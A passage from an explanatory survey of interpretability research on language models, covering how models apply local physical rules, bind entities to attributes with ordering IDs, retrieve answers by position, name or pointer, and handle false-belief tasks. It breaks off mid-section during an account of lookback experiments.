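A general rule should not depend on irrelevant details. A painting or a city north of Ali is still north of Ali after Ali turns around. But people and models both did better when the landmark was a distant city than when it was a nearby painting. Both also correctly answered that soup on a stove gets warmer when someone turns the stove on, but they tended to give the same answer for soup on a table.

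In questions that differed only in the food on the table, 79% of people answered that coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. Gemma 4 12B was even more sensitive to such changes. Carelessness does not explain the human errors, because people in a second group often repeated their mistakes when they again saw questions they had failed.

Studdiford and Lupyan then examined which attention heads produce this pattern. For each problem, they wrote three variants that change something relevant, such as "north" to "south", and three that change something irrelevant, such as "painting" to "mountain". They replaced the activations of one head at a time with its activations from a variant and measured how the scores of the two answers changed. Some heads had more effect when the relation changed, and others when the content changed.

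Switching off the content-sensitive heads of Gemma 4 12B quickly reduced the match between its answers and human accuracy. Switching off the heads that responded to abstract relations reduced this match less than switching off random heads did. The model's own accuracy followed the same pattern, though less strongly. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that pattern matching on specific content makes the model's answers resemble people's, even though the model also has more abstract representations.

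This supports local rules, but only for one kind of model. Gemma 4 12B matched people best, but it answered only 61% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The much more accurate models resembled people less because they avoided many of the errors people make, and Studdiford and Lupyan did not examine those models' internals. Removing the abstract heads could also have had a small effect because other heads compensated for the loss, which is known as self-repair.

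The evidence that models represent something more general than individual facts is narrower. The plausibility directions carry over from physical to biological impossibility, which a list of facts about ice and fire would not explain, but this finding concerns judgements about finished sentences. Othello-GPT shows that training on next-token prediction can produce a complete representation of the board that controls the output, but its world has only 64 squares and fixed rules. Neither finding shows that models have a rule for change that works across everyday situations.

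On balance, the evidence from models whose internals researchers have examined fits many local rules better than one general physical model. Each rule may cover more than a single sentence, and several can contribute to a shared state, as they may in one-layer Othello-GPT. Reliance on local rules does not set models apart from people, who made many of the same errors, though Studdiford and Lupyan point out that a person can step back and notice the mistake about the painting. High scores do not establish whether the strongest models have acquired a more general rule or just enough local ones to cover the questions. To find out, researchers could change a model's internal representation of a single quantity, such as the hardness of a floor, and check whether its predictions change consistently for glasses, eggs and rubber balls.

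## How a model keeps track of who has what in a story

To say who has the coffee after reading "Bob has the beer and Carla has the coffee", a model has to represent which drink goes with which person. If it represented only the two people and the two drinks, it couldn't distinguish this story from "Bob has the coffee and Carla has the beer". Researchers call the problem of representing these pairings the binding problem.

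The model has to hold these pairs in its activations until it needs one to answer a question. It can't retrieve them from its parameters, as it does Merkel's mother tongue, because they can change from story to story. Following the story of Sally and Anne requires the same ability, since the reader has to remember which container holds the marble.

### Beakers whose contents change

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for the state of objects in the activations of two earlier models, BART and T5. Each has a decoder, which writes the continuation, and an encoder, which reads the whole text in both directions. The encoder's vector at an object's first mention can therefore reflect what happens to the object later in the text, which is impossible in GPT-type models.

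One set of texts described the amount and colour of the liquid in each of several beakers, then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The researchers trained both models further on these texts, then trained a linear probe to read each beaker's final contents from the vectors at its initial description. With T5, the probe was right for 75.5% of the beakers, compared with 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed and 64.9% for the best result from a network with random weights. It got every beaker right in only 14.3% of scenes.

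To test whether the decoder uses these states, Li and colleagues wrote pairs of texts that began with the same beakers. The first text ended by emptying the first beaker, and the second text ended by emptying the second. In the encoder's output for the first text, they replaced the vectors at the description of the second beaker with those from the second text. The mixed vectors corresponded to a scene that neither text described, with both beakers empty. T5's next instruction was compatible with this scene in 75.4% of cases, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% when it received the unmixed vectors.

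The model evidently represents a beaker's state at the words that describe it, at least in these texts. But in the second dataset, transcripts of a text adventure game, the probe could read an object's state almost as well from the words for a different object. The experiments also don't show how a model links two words, such as "Carla" and "coffee".

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model attaches a matching label, or binding ID, to both members of a pair. For person e and drink a in pair k,

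vector at the person = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

vector at the drink = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Each f term depends only on who the person is or what the drink is, and each b term depends only on which pair that person or drink belongs to. To answer a question about Carla, the model retrieves the drink whose binding ID matches hers. The two b vectors for a pair don't have to be equal, as long as later layers can match them.

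The main experiments used LLaMA 30B and texts about where people live, such as one in which Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. To name each person's city, the model had to get the person's country from the text and that country's capital from its parameters. When the researchers replaced the activations at "France" with those at the first country in another text, the model gave the new country's capital for Alice and still answered "Bangkok" for Bob.

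They then changed only the binding IDs. Averaging the difference between the vectors at the second and first countries over 500 samples removes the effect of any particular country and leaves b_A(1) − b_A(0). Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should swap their IDs. The same procedure works for the people. The table shows what should happen to Bob and Carla, with the IDs in brackets, and how often LLaMA still gave the original answers in the corresponding test with countries.

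| IDs exchanged | People | Drinks | Bob's drink | Original answers, first and second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bob (0), Carla (1) | beer (0), coffee (1) | beer | 99%, 100% |
| Drinks | Bob (0), Carla (1) | beer (1), coffee (0) | coffee | 0%, 3% |
| People | Bob (1), Carla (0) | beer (0), coffee (1) | coffee | 0%, 1% |
| Both | Bob (1), Carla (0) | beer (1), coffee (0) | beer | 97%, 99% |

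The last row is the most informative because the second change restored the original answers. If the added vectors had merely damaged the activations, a second change would have made the answers worse. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

Binding IDs also carry over between tasks. When Feng and Steinhardt erased the IDs from texts with three people and three countries, accuracy fell to about one in three, the level of chance. Adding IDs taken from texts about coloured shapes raised it to 71%, compared with 88% for IDs from the original task. The model evidently uses much the same labels for people and countries as for shapes and colours. Every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tested used binding IDs, and the interventions worked better in larger models. However, they also found a question-answering task where the model used a different mechanism, which they call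 direct binding.

### First, second, third

Feng and Steinhardt tested whether a binding ID records a word's position in the text. They altered the position information that the attention heads use, as though the two people had changed places, and the model's answers hardly changed. But the ID could still be an ordinal number, such as "second", that the model computed and added to the vector before the researchers altered the position information.

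Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found such numbers, which they call ordering IDs. They gave Llama 2 7B texts that placed seven objects in seven boxes, beginning with the coffee in Box Z, the stone in Box M and the map in Box H, and had it complete "Box Z contains the". They collected the activations at the box's letter in 1,000 such incomplete sentences and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, the activations lined up along one direction in the order the boxes had appeared.

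Moving the vector for Box Z one step along this direction changed the answer to "stone", and moving it two steps changed it to "map". Three steps should have produced "coat", the fourth object, but produced "map" again, and four steps produced "string", the fifth. Dai and colleagues suggest that answers repeat or get skipped because each ordering ID covers a range of values, so a step of fixed size may stay within one range or jump over the next.

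Two further tests separate order from token position. Putting filler words such as "I will find out that" at the start moves every box to a later token position without changing the order. The length of the filler had almost no correlation with a box's position along the direction. The same ordering appeared when the researchers compared boxes at the same token position but different places in the order.

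However, an ordering ID does not represent that a box contains an object. When the text said only that the coffee and Box Z were scattered around, their ordering IDs still matched nearly as well. Matching IDs are enough to answer a question when each object appears beside its box, but the information that the object is inside the box must come from elsewhere. The study also examined only the activations in the question, so it does not show how the model assigns the IDs while reading the story. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a subspace for related pairs that kept its overall structure when the researchers shuffled the text, and steering within it still changed the model's answers.

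### A circuit that passes on the position

Which components use this information? Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced them in the first Llama 7B, using the same kind of text about seven boxes. They looked for a circuit, a set of components that can do the task together, with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. They found 72 attention heads in four groups:

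1. **Structure readers** work at the earlier mention of the box and appear to gather information about its part of the sentence.
2. **Position detectors** work at the box's letter in the question and pick up where the right object stands in the list.
3. **Position transmitters** carry this information to the last token.
4. **Value fetchers** use it to attend to the object, then copy the object to the output.

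Prakash and colleagues identified the roles of the last three groups by patching. In one example, they copied activations from a question about the third box in one text into a question about the first box in a second text. If the heads carried the object, the model would output the third object from the first text, a computer. If they carried the position, it would output the third object from the second text, a cross. Most position detectors and transmitters carried the position. The role of the structure readers is less certain, because the researchers inferred it only from where those heads attend.

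They then checked whether fine-tuning, or further training, had replaced this circuit in Vicuna, Goat and FLoat, which are all fine-tuned versions of Llama 7B. The table shows each complete model's accuracy and its accuracy with every head outside the circuit fixed at its average output. Guessing among the seven objects would give 14%.

| Model | Further training | Complete model | The 72 heads alone |
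|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat 7B | arithmetic, with a limited update to the weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat 7B | arithmetic, with all weights adjusted | 82% | 72% |

Training on arithmetic made the models better at keeping track of what is in each box. The original circuit explains most, but not all, of their performance. The complete circuits that the researchers found in Goat and FLoat each had 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones, and performed the same functions as the original circuit.

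To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues copied head outputs from the fine-tuned models into the original Llama while both processed the same text. Copying the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. These heads act last, so their outputs also reflect any improvement in earlier steps, and this result alone does not show which step improved. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also raised Llama's accuracy substantially, which shows that the fine-tuned models were passing on better position information.

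### Three ways to find the answer

Retrieving the answer by position works well in stories with two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that this becomes unreliable in longer stories, and that models combine it with two other ways of retrieving the answer. Suppose a model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and is then asked what Tim loves.

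- **Positional retrieval** uses the fact that Tim belongs to the fourth pair and takes the drink or food from the fourth pair.
- **Lexical retrieval** uses the name in the question, Tim, to find what goes with him.
- **Reflexive retrieval** uses a pointer to the answer itself, tea.

All of them lead to tea, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. To tell them apart, the researchers gave the model a second story in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked it what Ann loves. They copied the vector at the last token of this question into the question about Tim, just before the layer where the model fetches the answer.

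| Information in the copied vector | Where it leads in the first story | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The second pair | Joe and jam | jam |
| The name Ann | Ann and ale | ale |
| A pointer to pie | the word "pie" | pie |
| None that the model uses | Tim and tea | tea |

The question "Who loves tea?" helps explain reflexive retrieval, which sounds circular because the model seems to need the answer in order to find it. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, which comes later, so the model can't search for a name marked with "tea". But the position at "tea" can copy a pointer to Tim from the earlier word. When "tea" appears again in the question, the model retrieves this pointer and uses it to find Tim. Using a stored reference to find an earlier token is an example of a lookback, which also matters for beliefs.

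The copied vector might, however, contain the answer "pie" instead of a pointer to it. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second story so that Ann loved cod, which the first story never mentioned. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the vector at the same layer as before, but it did when they copied it one layer later, after the model had fetched the answer. So the earlier vector held a pointer, which the model could not use without the word "cod" in the first story.

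### When position becomes unreliable

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using lists of up to 20 groups. Some groups had three members, as in a sentence about who played which kind of music on which instrument. In Gemma 2 2B, position almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group, but in the middle of a list of 20 it determined only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from nearby groups, which suggests that the model represents a group's position only roughly.

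The model instead relies more on reflexive retrieval when the answer comes first in its group, as with "Who loves tea?", and more on lexical retrieval when the answer comes last.

The researchers combined all three in a formula for the score of the answer in group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex [i = i_L] + w_ref [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on where that group is in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 for the group named in it and 0 for all others. The weights for lexical and reflexive retrieval also vary with the group.

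The following invented numbers show how the scores could add up after the patch in the story about Tim. They imitate the middle of a long list, where the bell curve is wide.

| | ale | jam | pie | tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Lexical | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reflexive | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1.8** | **1.0** | **1.1** | **0.1** |
| **Probability** | **47%** | **21%** | **23%** | **9%** |

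Position alone favours jam, but lexical retrieval adds 1.2 to ale's score, which is enough for ale to win. Ale also gets some support from being next to jam in the list, which widens its lead. In an ordinary run, all three would support the same answer, and the model would be much more likely to get it right.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the average probabilities that Gemma produced after such patches and comparing its predictions with held-out results. They measured similarity with a score that equals 1 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The formula scored about 0.95, while a version with only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. These scores measure how well the formula predicts averages over 150 patches, not how often it predicts individual answers. Removing reflexive retrieval reduced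 the score from 0.95 to 0.69 when the answer came first in its group, but only from 0.94 to 0.92 when it came last.

The pattern remained when the researchers varied the wording and put irrelevant sentences between the groups. But with about 10,000 tokens of filler, lexical retrieval became weaker, and positional retrieval became very imprecise in the first half of the text, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

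### Pairs that the text does not state

In all these experiments, the text states which things belong together. In other texts, the reader has to infer this. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" refers to Paul, but changing the last word to "available" makes "he" refer to George. Sentence pairs like this are called Winograd schemas, and resolving this one takes some knowledge of what happens when one person calls another.

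Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, studied 200 such pairs to find out whether models build a situation model, a representation of the people, things and relations that a text implies. They concentrated on ALBERT, which fills in missing words and uses the same 64 attention heads in every layer. ALBERT preferred the right name in both sentences for 31.5% of the pairs, compared with 51% for GPT-4 and 94.1% for people. They used only pairs that ALBERT got right in the experiments on its internals.

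The researchers swapped activations between the two sentences of a pair and measured how the model's preference for the right name changed. Of the 64 heads, 23 had a significant effect in at least one layer. Some of these heads first moved information from the deciding word, such as "successful", to other parts of the sentence, including the comma. Others then moved it to the two names, and in the final layer one head attended from the missing pronoun to one of the names.

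For comparison, Yamakoshi and colleagues wrote sentences in which grammar alone determines the answer. In "They tried to call George but ___ weren't", the plural verb rules out George. In these sentences, the information went more directly from the verb to the missing pronoun. Swapping activations between sentences that ended in synonyms, such as "accessible" and "available", had no significant effect, so the heads were not just responding to a change of wording.

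This partly separate route is consistent with a situation model, but it could also reflect simpler associations. For example, a pie is more likely than a boat to be "tasty", whatever the rest of the sentence contains. A further analysis by Yamakoshi and colleagues makes this an unlikely explanation for their results, though they do not rule out such shortcuts. Even without such shortcuts, choosing between two names may require the model to represent only that a caller can succeed or fail and that the person called can be available or busy.

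## What false-belief tests show about behaviour

Psychologists use false-belief tasks such as the Sally-Anne story to test whether people can infer what a character believes. Since 2023, researchers have given language models hundreds of variants of these tasks. The results range from complete failure to adult-level performance, depending on the model, the wording and the scoring.

### A bag of popcorn and a cat in a basket

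In an unexpected-contents task, a container holds something other than what its label indicates. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, used a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label but doesn't look inside. The model then completes two sentences. In one, Sam opens the bag and sees that it is full of ____, and the correct answer is "popcorn". In the other, she calls a friend to say that she has found a bag full of ____, and the correct answer is "chocolate".

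The Sally-Anne story is a change-of-location task. In one of Kosinski's versions, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. The correct predictions are that when John comes home, the cat will jump out of the box, but John will look for it in the basket.

Kosinski's test had 20 newly written tasks of each type. Each task included a false-belief story and three versions in which the character's belief is true. In the popcorn task, for example, Sam looks inside the bag, or the label is correct, or her cousin tells her what the bag contains. Another four stories repeated these with popcorn and chocolate swapped. Each of the eight stories had two sentences to complete, and a model had to get all 16 right to solve the task. A model that got the facts of every story right but always gave the character a false belief would complete 10 of the 16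 sentences correctly and solve no tasks.

In Kosinski's tests, the smaller and older models solved none of the false-belief tasks. GPT-3-davinci-003 (November 2022) and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) each solved 20%, and GPT-4 (June 2023) solved 75%. GPT-4 did better on unexpected contents (90%) than on changes of location (60%). Kosinski compares GPT-4's overall score with that of six-year-old children, but studies of children usually use less strict scoring.

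Davinci-003 solved 90% of the tasks in their original form and 60% after Kosinski revised them, but only 20% once it also had to get the true-belief stories right. Much of its earlier success therefore did not depend on what the characters knew. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75% over the same changes.

### Small changes that should reverse the answer

Kosinski added the true-belief stories after criticism of his first version. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) had changed the popcorn and cat stories so that the character should no longer hold the false belief. He tested the same davinci-003 model on them, calling it GPT-3.5. The table shows what the model predicted the character would believe.

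| Change to the story | Reasonable answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | chocolate (95%) |
| Sam cannot read | no reason to say chocolate | chocolate (98%) |
| A friend Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | popcorn | chocolate (97%) |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | chocolate (87%) |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | box | chest, the original place (94%) |
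| The cat is on the containers, not in them | box | basket (97%) |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | box | basket (97%) |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | box | basket (99%) |

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than an average score. A machine that answers 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly but gets 213 × 261 wrong has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply. Kosinski replies that eight examples based on two of his 40 tasks are anecdotes, and that no set of failures can prove that a model lacks theory of mind.

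Some failures are also ambiguous. With the transparent bag, the model still favoured popcorn (58%) when the sentence was about what Sam loves eating. An accidental double space in the prompt changed that answer to chocolate. The story about Mark also includes a statement that neither man knows what happened while he was away, which may suggest the wrong answer.

The model may also have failed on transparent containers for reasons unrelated to belief. Kosinski suggests that it did not understand transparency, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) reports that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. But difficulty with transparency does not explain the failures on the stories involving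 the friend's advice or Sam's inability to read. In a similar story, where Sam's cousin told her to ignore the label, GPT-4 correctly answered "popcorn" 99.6% of the time.

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) applied Ullman's changes more systematically. They wrote up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's original stories and added true-belief versions of the unexpected-contents stories, for 183 questions in total. They tested 15 models, including the March 2023 version of GPT-4, on these and five other sets of social questions. Accuracy fell on the altered stories. On questions about faux pas, even the best model did worse than a program that always gave the most common answer. Shapira and colleagues concluded that the models had some of the relevant abilities but relied on shallow rules.

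### Comparison with adults

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B with people. According to the summary in *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, the people and the models all scored near the maximum on false-belief questions. GPT-4 was better than people at recognising irony, while the other two models were worse.

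GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had difficulty with questions about faux pas, while Llama 2 did at least as well as people. Further analysis suggested that Llama 2 was biased towards answering that a character didn't know something. Someone who commits a faux pas typically doesn't know the relevant fact, so this bias produces right answers whether or not the model has followed the story.

### Shortcuts and how to block them

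False-belief questions allow similar shortcuts. In one story from the set that researchers used in two of the 2026 studies, David stores wine in the garage and takes a drink from the fridge. While he is out, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes back, and the passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the", where the right answer is the garage.

If the passage left out David's drink and said only that Marta moved the wine somewhere cooler, the garage would be the only place mentioned, and a model could answer correctly by copying it. Naming both places the same number of times prevents this.

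A model could also repeat whichever place comes last in the text. This gives the wrong answer here, but it would give the right one if Marta moved the wine "into the fridge from the garage". Researchers therefore put each place last in half of the passages, so that repeating the last place is right only half of the time, the same as guessing. They vary which place comes first for the same reason.

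A model may also have seen published stories and their answers in training. Writing new stories helps, as does searching the training data when it is public. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) rewrote Ullman's versions with new details, such as a see-through shoe box full of toys. But a model could still have learned the general pattern that the character who leaves the room is wrong. The best control is a nearly identical story in which the character stays and sees the object being moved. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) designed all its items to prevent a model from answering by copying, repeating the last place or recognising a standard story.

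### Open models on 192 balanced passages

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models from the Pythia, Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 families. They used 12 stories in 16 versions each, which makes 192 passages. The versions varied four things: whether the character saw the move, whether the last sentence contained "thinks" or an action such as "looks for", and which place came first and last. Both places appeared twice in every passage. For the wine story, the model's preference is

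log odds = log P(garage) − log P(fridge)

A positive value means the model favours the original place. Only 14 of the 41 models (34%) reliably favoured it more when David had been away than when he had seen the move. The models averaged 56.4% correct, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 13B, reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Larger models generally did better, but none of the seven additional models tested separately, most of them with about 70 billion parameters, scored above 73.4%.

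In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 open-weight models on the same 192 passages. They searched OLMo 2's training data and did not find the passages. The table shows OLMo 2's accuracy at the end of its main training, before the later stages, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 74.5% above. The first three rows show what simple rules would score, for comparison.

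| | False belief, "thinks" | False belief, action | True belief, "thinks" | True belief, action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: last place mentioned | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rule: always the original place | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Rule: original place after "thinks", otherwise new place | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 56% | 4% | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 94% | 54% | 19% | 90% | 64% |
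| OLMo 2 32B | 98% | 83% | 35% | 75% | 73% |

The 13B model would have scored 94% on a test that used only false-belief questions with "thinks". But when the character had seen the move, it wrongly gave the original place in 81% of the passages with "thinks", compared with 10% of those with an action. Overall, the word "thinks" affected its answers more than what the character had seen. The 32B model distinguished the two situations better, especially when the last sentence described an action. In those passages, it gave the original place 83% of the time for false beliefs and 25% for true ones.

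A plausible reason for the effect of "thinks" is that it hints David may be wrong, since someone who knew he was right would normally say that he "knows" where the wine is. In Trott and colleagues' data, this hint affected people about as much as it affected the average model, but what the character had seen affected people more than it affected any model.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested the effect of "thinks" by steering OLMo 2 7B Instruct. The steering direction was the mean difference in activations between passages with "thinks" and matching passages with an action instead. Adding it to the activations for action passages made the model more accurate on false beliefs and less accurate on true ones. Steering can therefore change the answer even when the story, including what David has seen, stays the same.

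Across the 17 models, training to follow instructions somewhat weakened the effect of "thinks", while training to reason strengthened it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured the probability of the next word directly, so the models could not write out their reasoning first. This may explain why the second finding seems to contradict the title of *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*.

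In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, a further study of OLMo 2 and Pythia, Trott (2026) also asked about the character who moves the object and therefore always knows where it is. OLMo 2 13B's answers about this character still varied with what the other character knew. Davinci-003 had shown a similar confusion when Ullman asked it about Mark.

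### Consistency across situations

A model that answers such questions correctly may still be using separate rules for different kinds of story. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested this on the May 2024 version of GPT-4o using two situations with the same logical structure. In one, Jason chooses between a nearby box and a basket about 50 steps away, each holding apples, oranges or both. In the other, a visitor to a film festival chooses between a film starting in 5 minutes and one starting in 90, each an action film, a romance or both. The prompts state what the character likes and believes, and GPT-4o predicts the choice.

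In both situations, GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a rule-based model that uses beliefs, desires and costs. But its predictions for the fruit correlated at only 0.48 with those for the matching films. When it had to infer mental states from the character's choice, the correlation between the two situations was 0.78 for beliefs and 0.18 for desires. GPT-4o also did not reliably predict the character's choice from the mental states it had inferred from that choice.

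Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no single causal model of how minds produce behaviour. They expected correlations close to 1 but give no figure for people. People might also treat a walk across a room differently from an 85-minute wait. Still, GPT-4o's answers do depend on the setting, so success on one kind of story may not generalise to others.

### GPT-5 and what scores leave open

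*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, which dates from August 2025 and is newer than the GPT models described so far, with games instead of false-belief questions. In one game, people and models played an employee who decides each day whether to work or shirk, while a program playing the employer decided whether to inspect and adapted to the player's choices. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. In rock-paper-scissors, it adjusted to opponents of different sophistication and did better than people. These results do not show how GPT-5 or later models would handle Ullman's altered stories.

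The three other models earned more when the prompt told them to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, and it predicted the employer's move better than chance. DeepSeek's payoff rose from 18.0 to 25.1, although its predictions were no better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash's payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking also tended to earn more, so some of the improvement may have come from being harder to predict. Sohail and colleagues caution that identical choices can come from different processes.

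The same is true of the 192 passages, even though their design blocks the simpler shortcuts. A model could score 100% by tracking what David has seen and inferring what he believes. Another could get the same score having only learned to name the original place whenever the text mentions that a character was away during the move. A story in which Marta phones David to tell him the wine has been moved could separate the two models, unless the second had also learned a rule for phone calls.

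## How a model works out what a character believes

A correct answer about David's wine does not show how a model reached it. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens inside three open-weight models when they answer questions about beliefs in very simple stories. It finds that the models systematically label each character, object and state by its order in the story, then use these labels to find what a character believes.

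### The CausalToM stories

In a typical story, Bob and Carla are working in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes is in one of the containers. If the story contains no information about who can see whom, Carla believes that the cup contains coffee and has no belief about the bottle, so the right answer about the bottle is "unknown". Other versions include this information. For example, if Bob can observe Carla's actions but she cannot observe his, Bob also believes that the cup contains coffee.

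The researchers wrote these stories, a dataset called CausalToM, because activation patching needs pairs of stories that differ in only one respect. Existing stories are hard to change this way. In one story from BigToM, an earlier set of belief tests, a gate opens to release floodwater. If the gate stays closed instead, the rest of the story no longer makes sense. The researchers could vary each part of a CausalToM story independently, choosing from 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 states.

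The stories are easier than the Sally-Anne test in two ways. The prompt explains that characters form a belief only when they act themselves or can observe the action, so the model doesn't need its own understanding of how people come to believe things. Also, no character holds a false belief, because each container gets one drink and keeps it. A character either knows what is inside or has no belief about it.

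Prakash and colleagues tested 15 models, and only three did the task reliably, scoring above 80% both with and without statements about visibility.

| Model | Without visibility statements | With visibility statements |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95% | 72% |
| OLMo-2-32B-Instruct | 81% | 68% |
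| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72% | 31% |

They studied the internals of the first three models in the table. Each experiment used 80 examples that the model answered correctly, so the results do not show what goes wrong when a model fails.

### What a lookback is

A lookback starts with a piece of information that identifies something in the text, such as "second character". This is the source reference. Attention heads copy it to two places:

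- One copy, the **address**, goes to a token in the story, where it sits beside information that the model may need later, the **payload**.
- The other copy, the **pointer**, goes to a later token, where the model will need the payload.

An attention head at the later token compares the pointer with the addresses at earlier tokens and copies the payload from the one that matches. If p is the pointer and a is an address, the strength of the match is

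score = (W_Q p) · (W_K a)

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. The two copies don't have to be identical, as long as this dot product is large.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that after these multiplications the pointer at the end of the prompt is (1, 3), the address at "beer" is (1, 0) and the address at "coffee" is (0, 1). The scores are then 1 for "beer" and 3 for "coffee". If these were the only two tokens and we left out the usual scaling, the softmax would give "coffee" 88% of the attention. If the pointer were (3, 1) instead, "beer" would get 88%, even though nothing at either word had changed.

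Prakash and colleagues suggest why training might lead to this arrangement. A model processes the story before the question, when nothing yet indicates which fact it will need. Storing each fact with an address and searching for the right one when the question comes is more efficient than preparing an answer to every possible question.

Lookbacks resemble induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the same token earlier. An induction head needs information copied only from the earlier token to the one after it, because the repeated token starts the search. In a lookback, the model also has to copy the reference into the position where the search starts.

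### From the story to the answer

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, Llama-3-70B answers it in four steps:

1. **Numbering.** The model gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, the kind of label that Dai and colleagues found for boxes. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second.
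2. **Binding.** The model copies the IDs of the character and the container to the drink. The vector at "coffee" then contains an address, "second character, second object", and a payload, "second drink".
3. **Binding lookback.** The question mentions Carla and the cup, and their IDs move from there to the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer". Together they form a pointer, which matches the address at "coffee". The model fetches the payload, "second drink".
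4. **Answer lookback.** "Second drink" now serves as a pointer. It matches the drink's own ID at "coffee", and the model fetches the word itself.

The table shows where the researchers found each piece of information in the model's 80 layers.

| Layers | Tokens | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Bob, Carla, bottle, cup | ordering IDs of the characters and containers |
| 33–38 | beer, coffee | those IDs, together with the drink's own ID |
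| 34–52 | final colon | ordering ID of the right drink |
| after 56 | final colon | the word "coffee" |

The answer lookback takes place between layers 52 and 56. The model needs this second search because the binding lookback reaches the word "coffee" but fetches only the drink's number. The word itself arrives about 20 layers later. Prakash and colleagues note on their project page that the circuit for the seven boxes contains a similar step, in which the model uses a position to find an object.

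If the question is about Carla and the bottle, the pointer is "second character, first object", which matches neither drink. When the researchers changed only the character's ID to match the container's, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to a drink. The model therefore seems to name a drink only when both IDs match, although the published algorithm has no step that outputs "unknown" when they don't.

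### From coffee to beer

The most convincing experiment concerns the drink's number at the final colon. It uses a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with another new drink. Asked about Carla and the cup, the model answers "coffee" for the first story and "tea" for the second. The researchers copied the vector at the colon from the second run into the first. The answer should then depend on what that vector contains:

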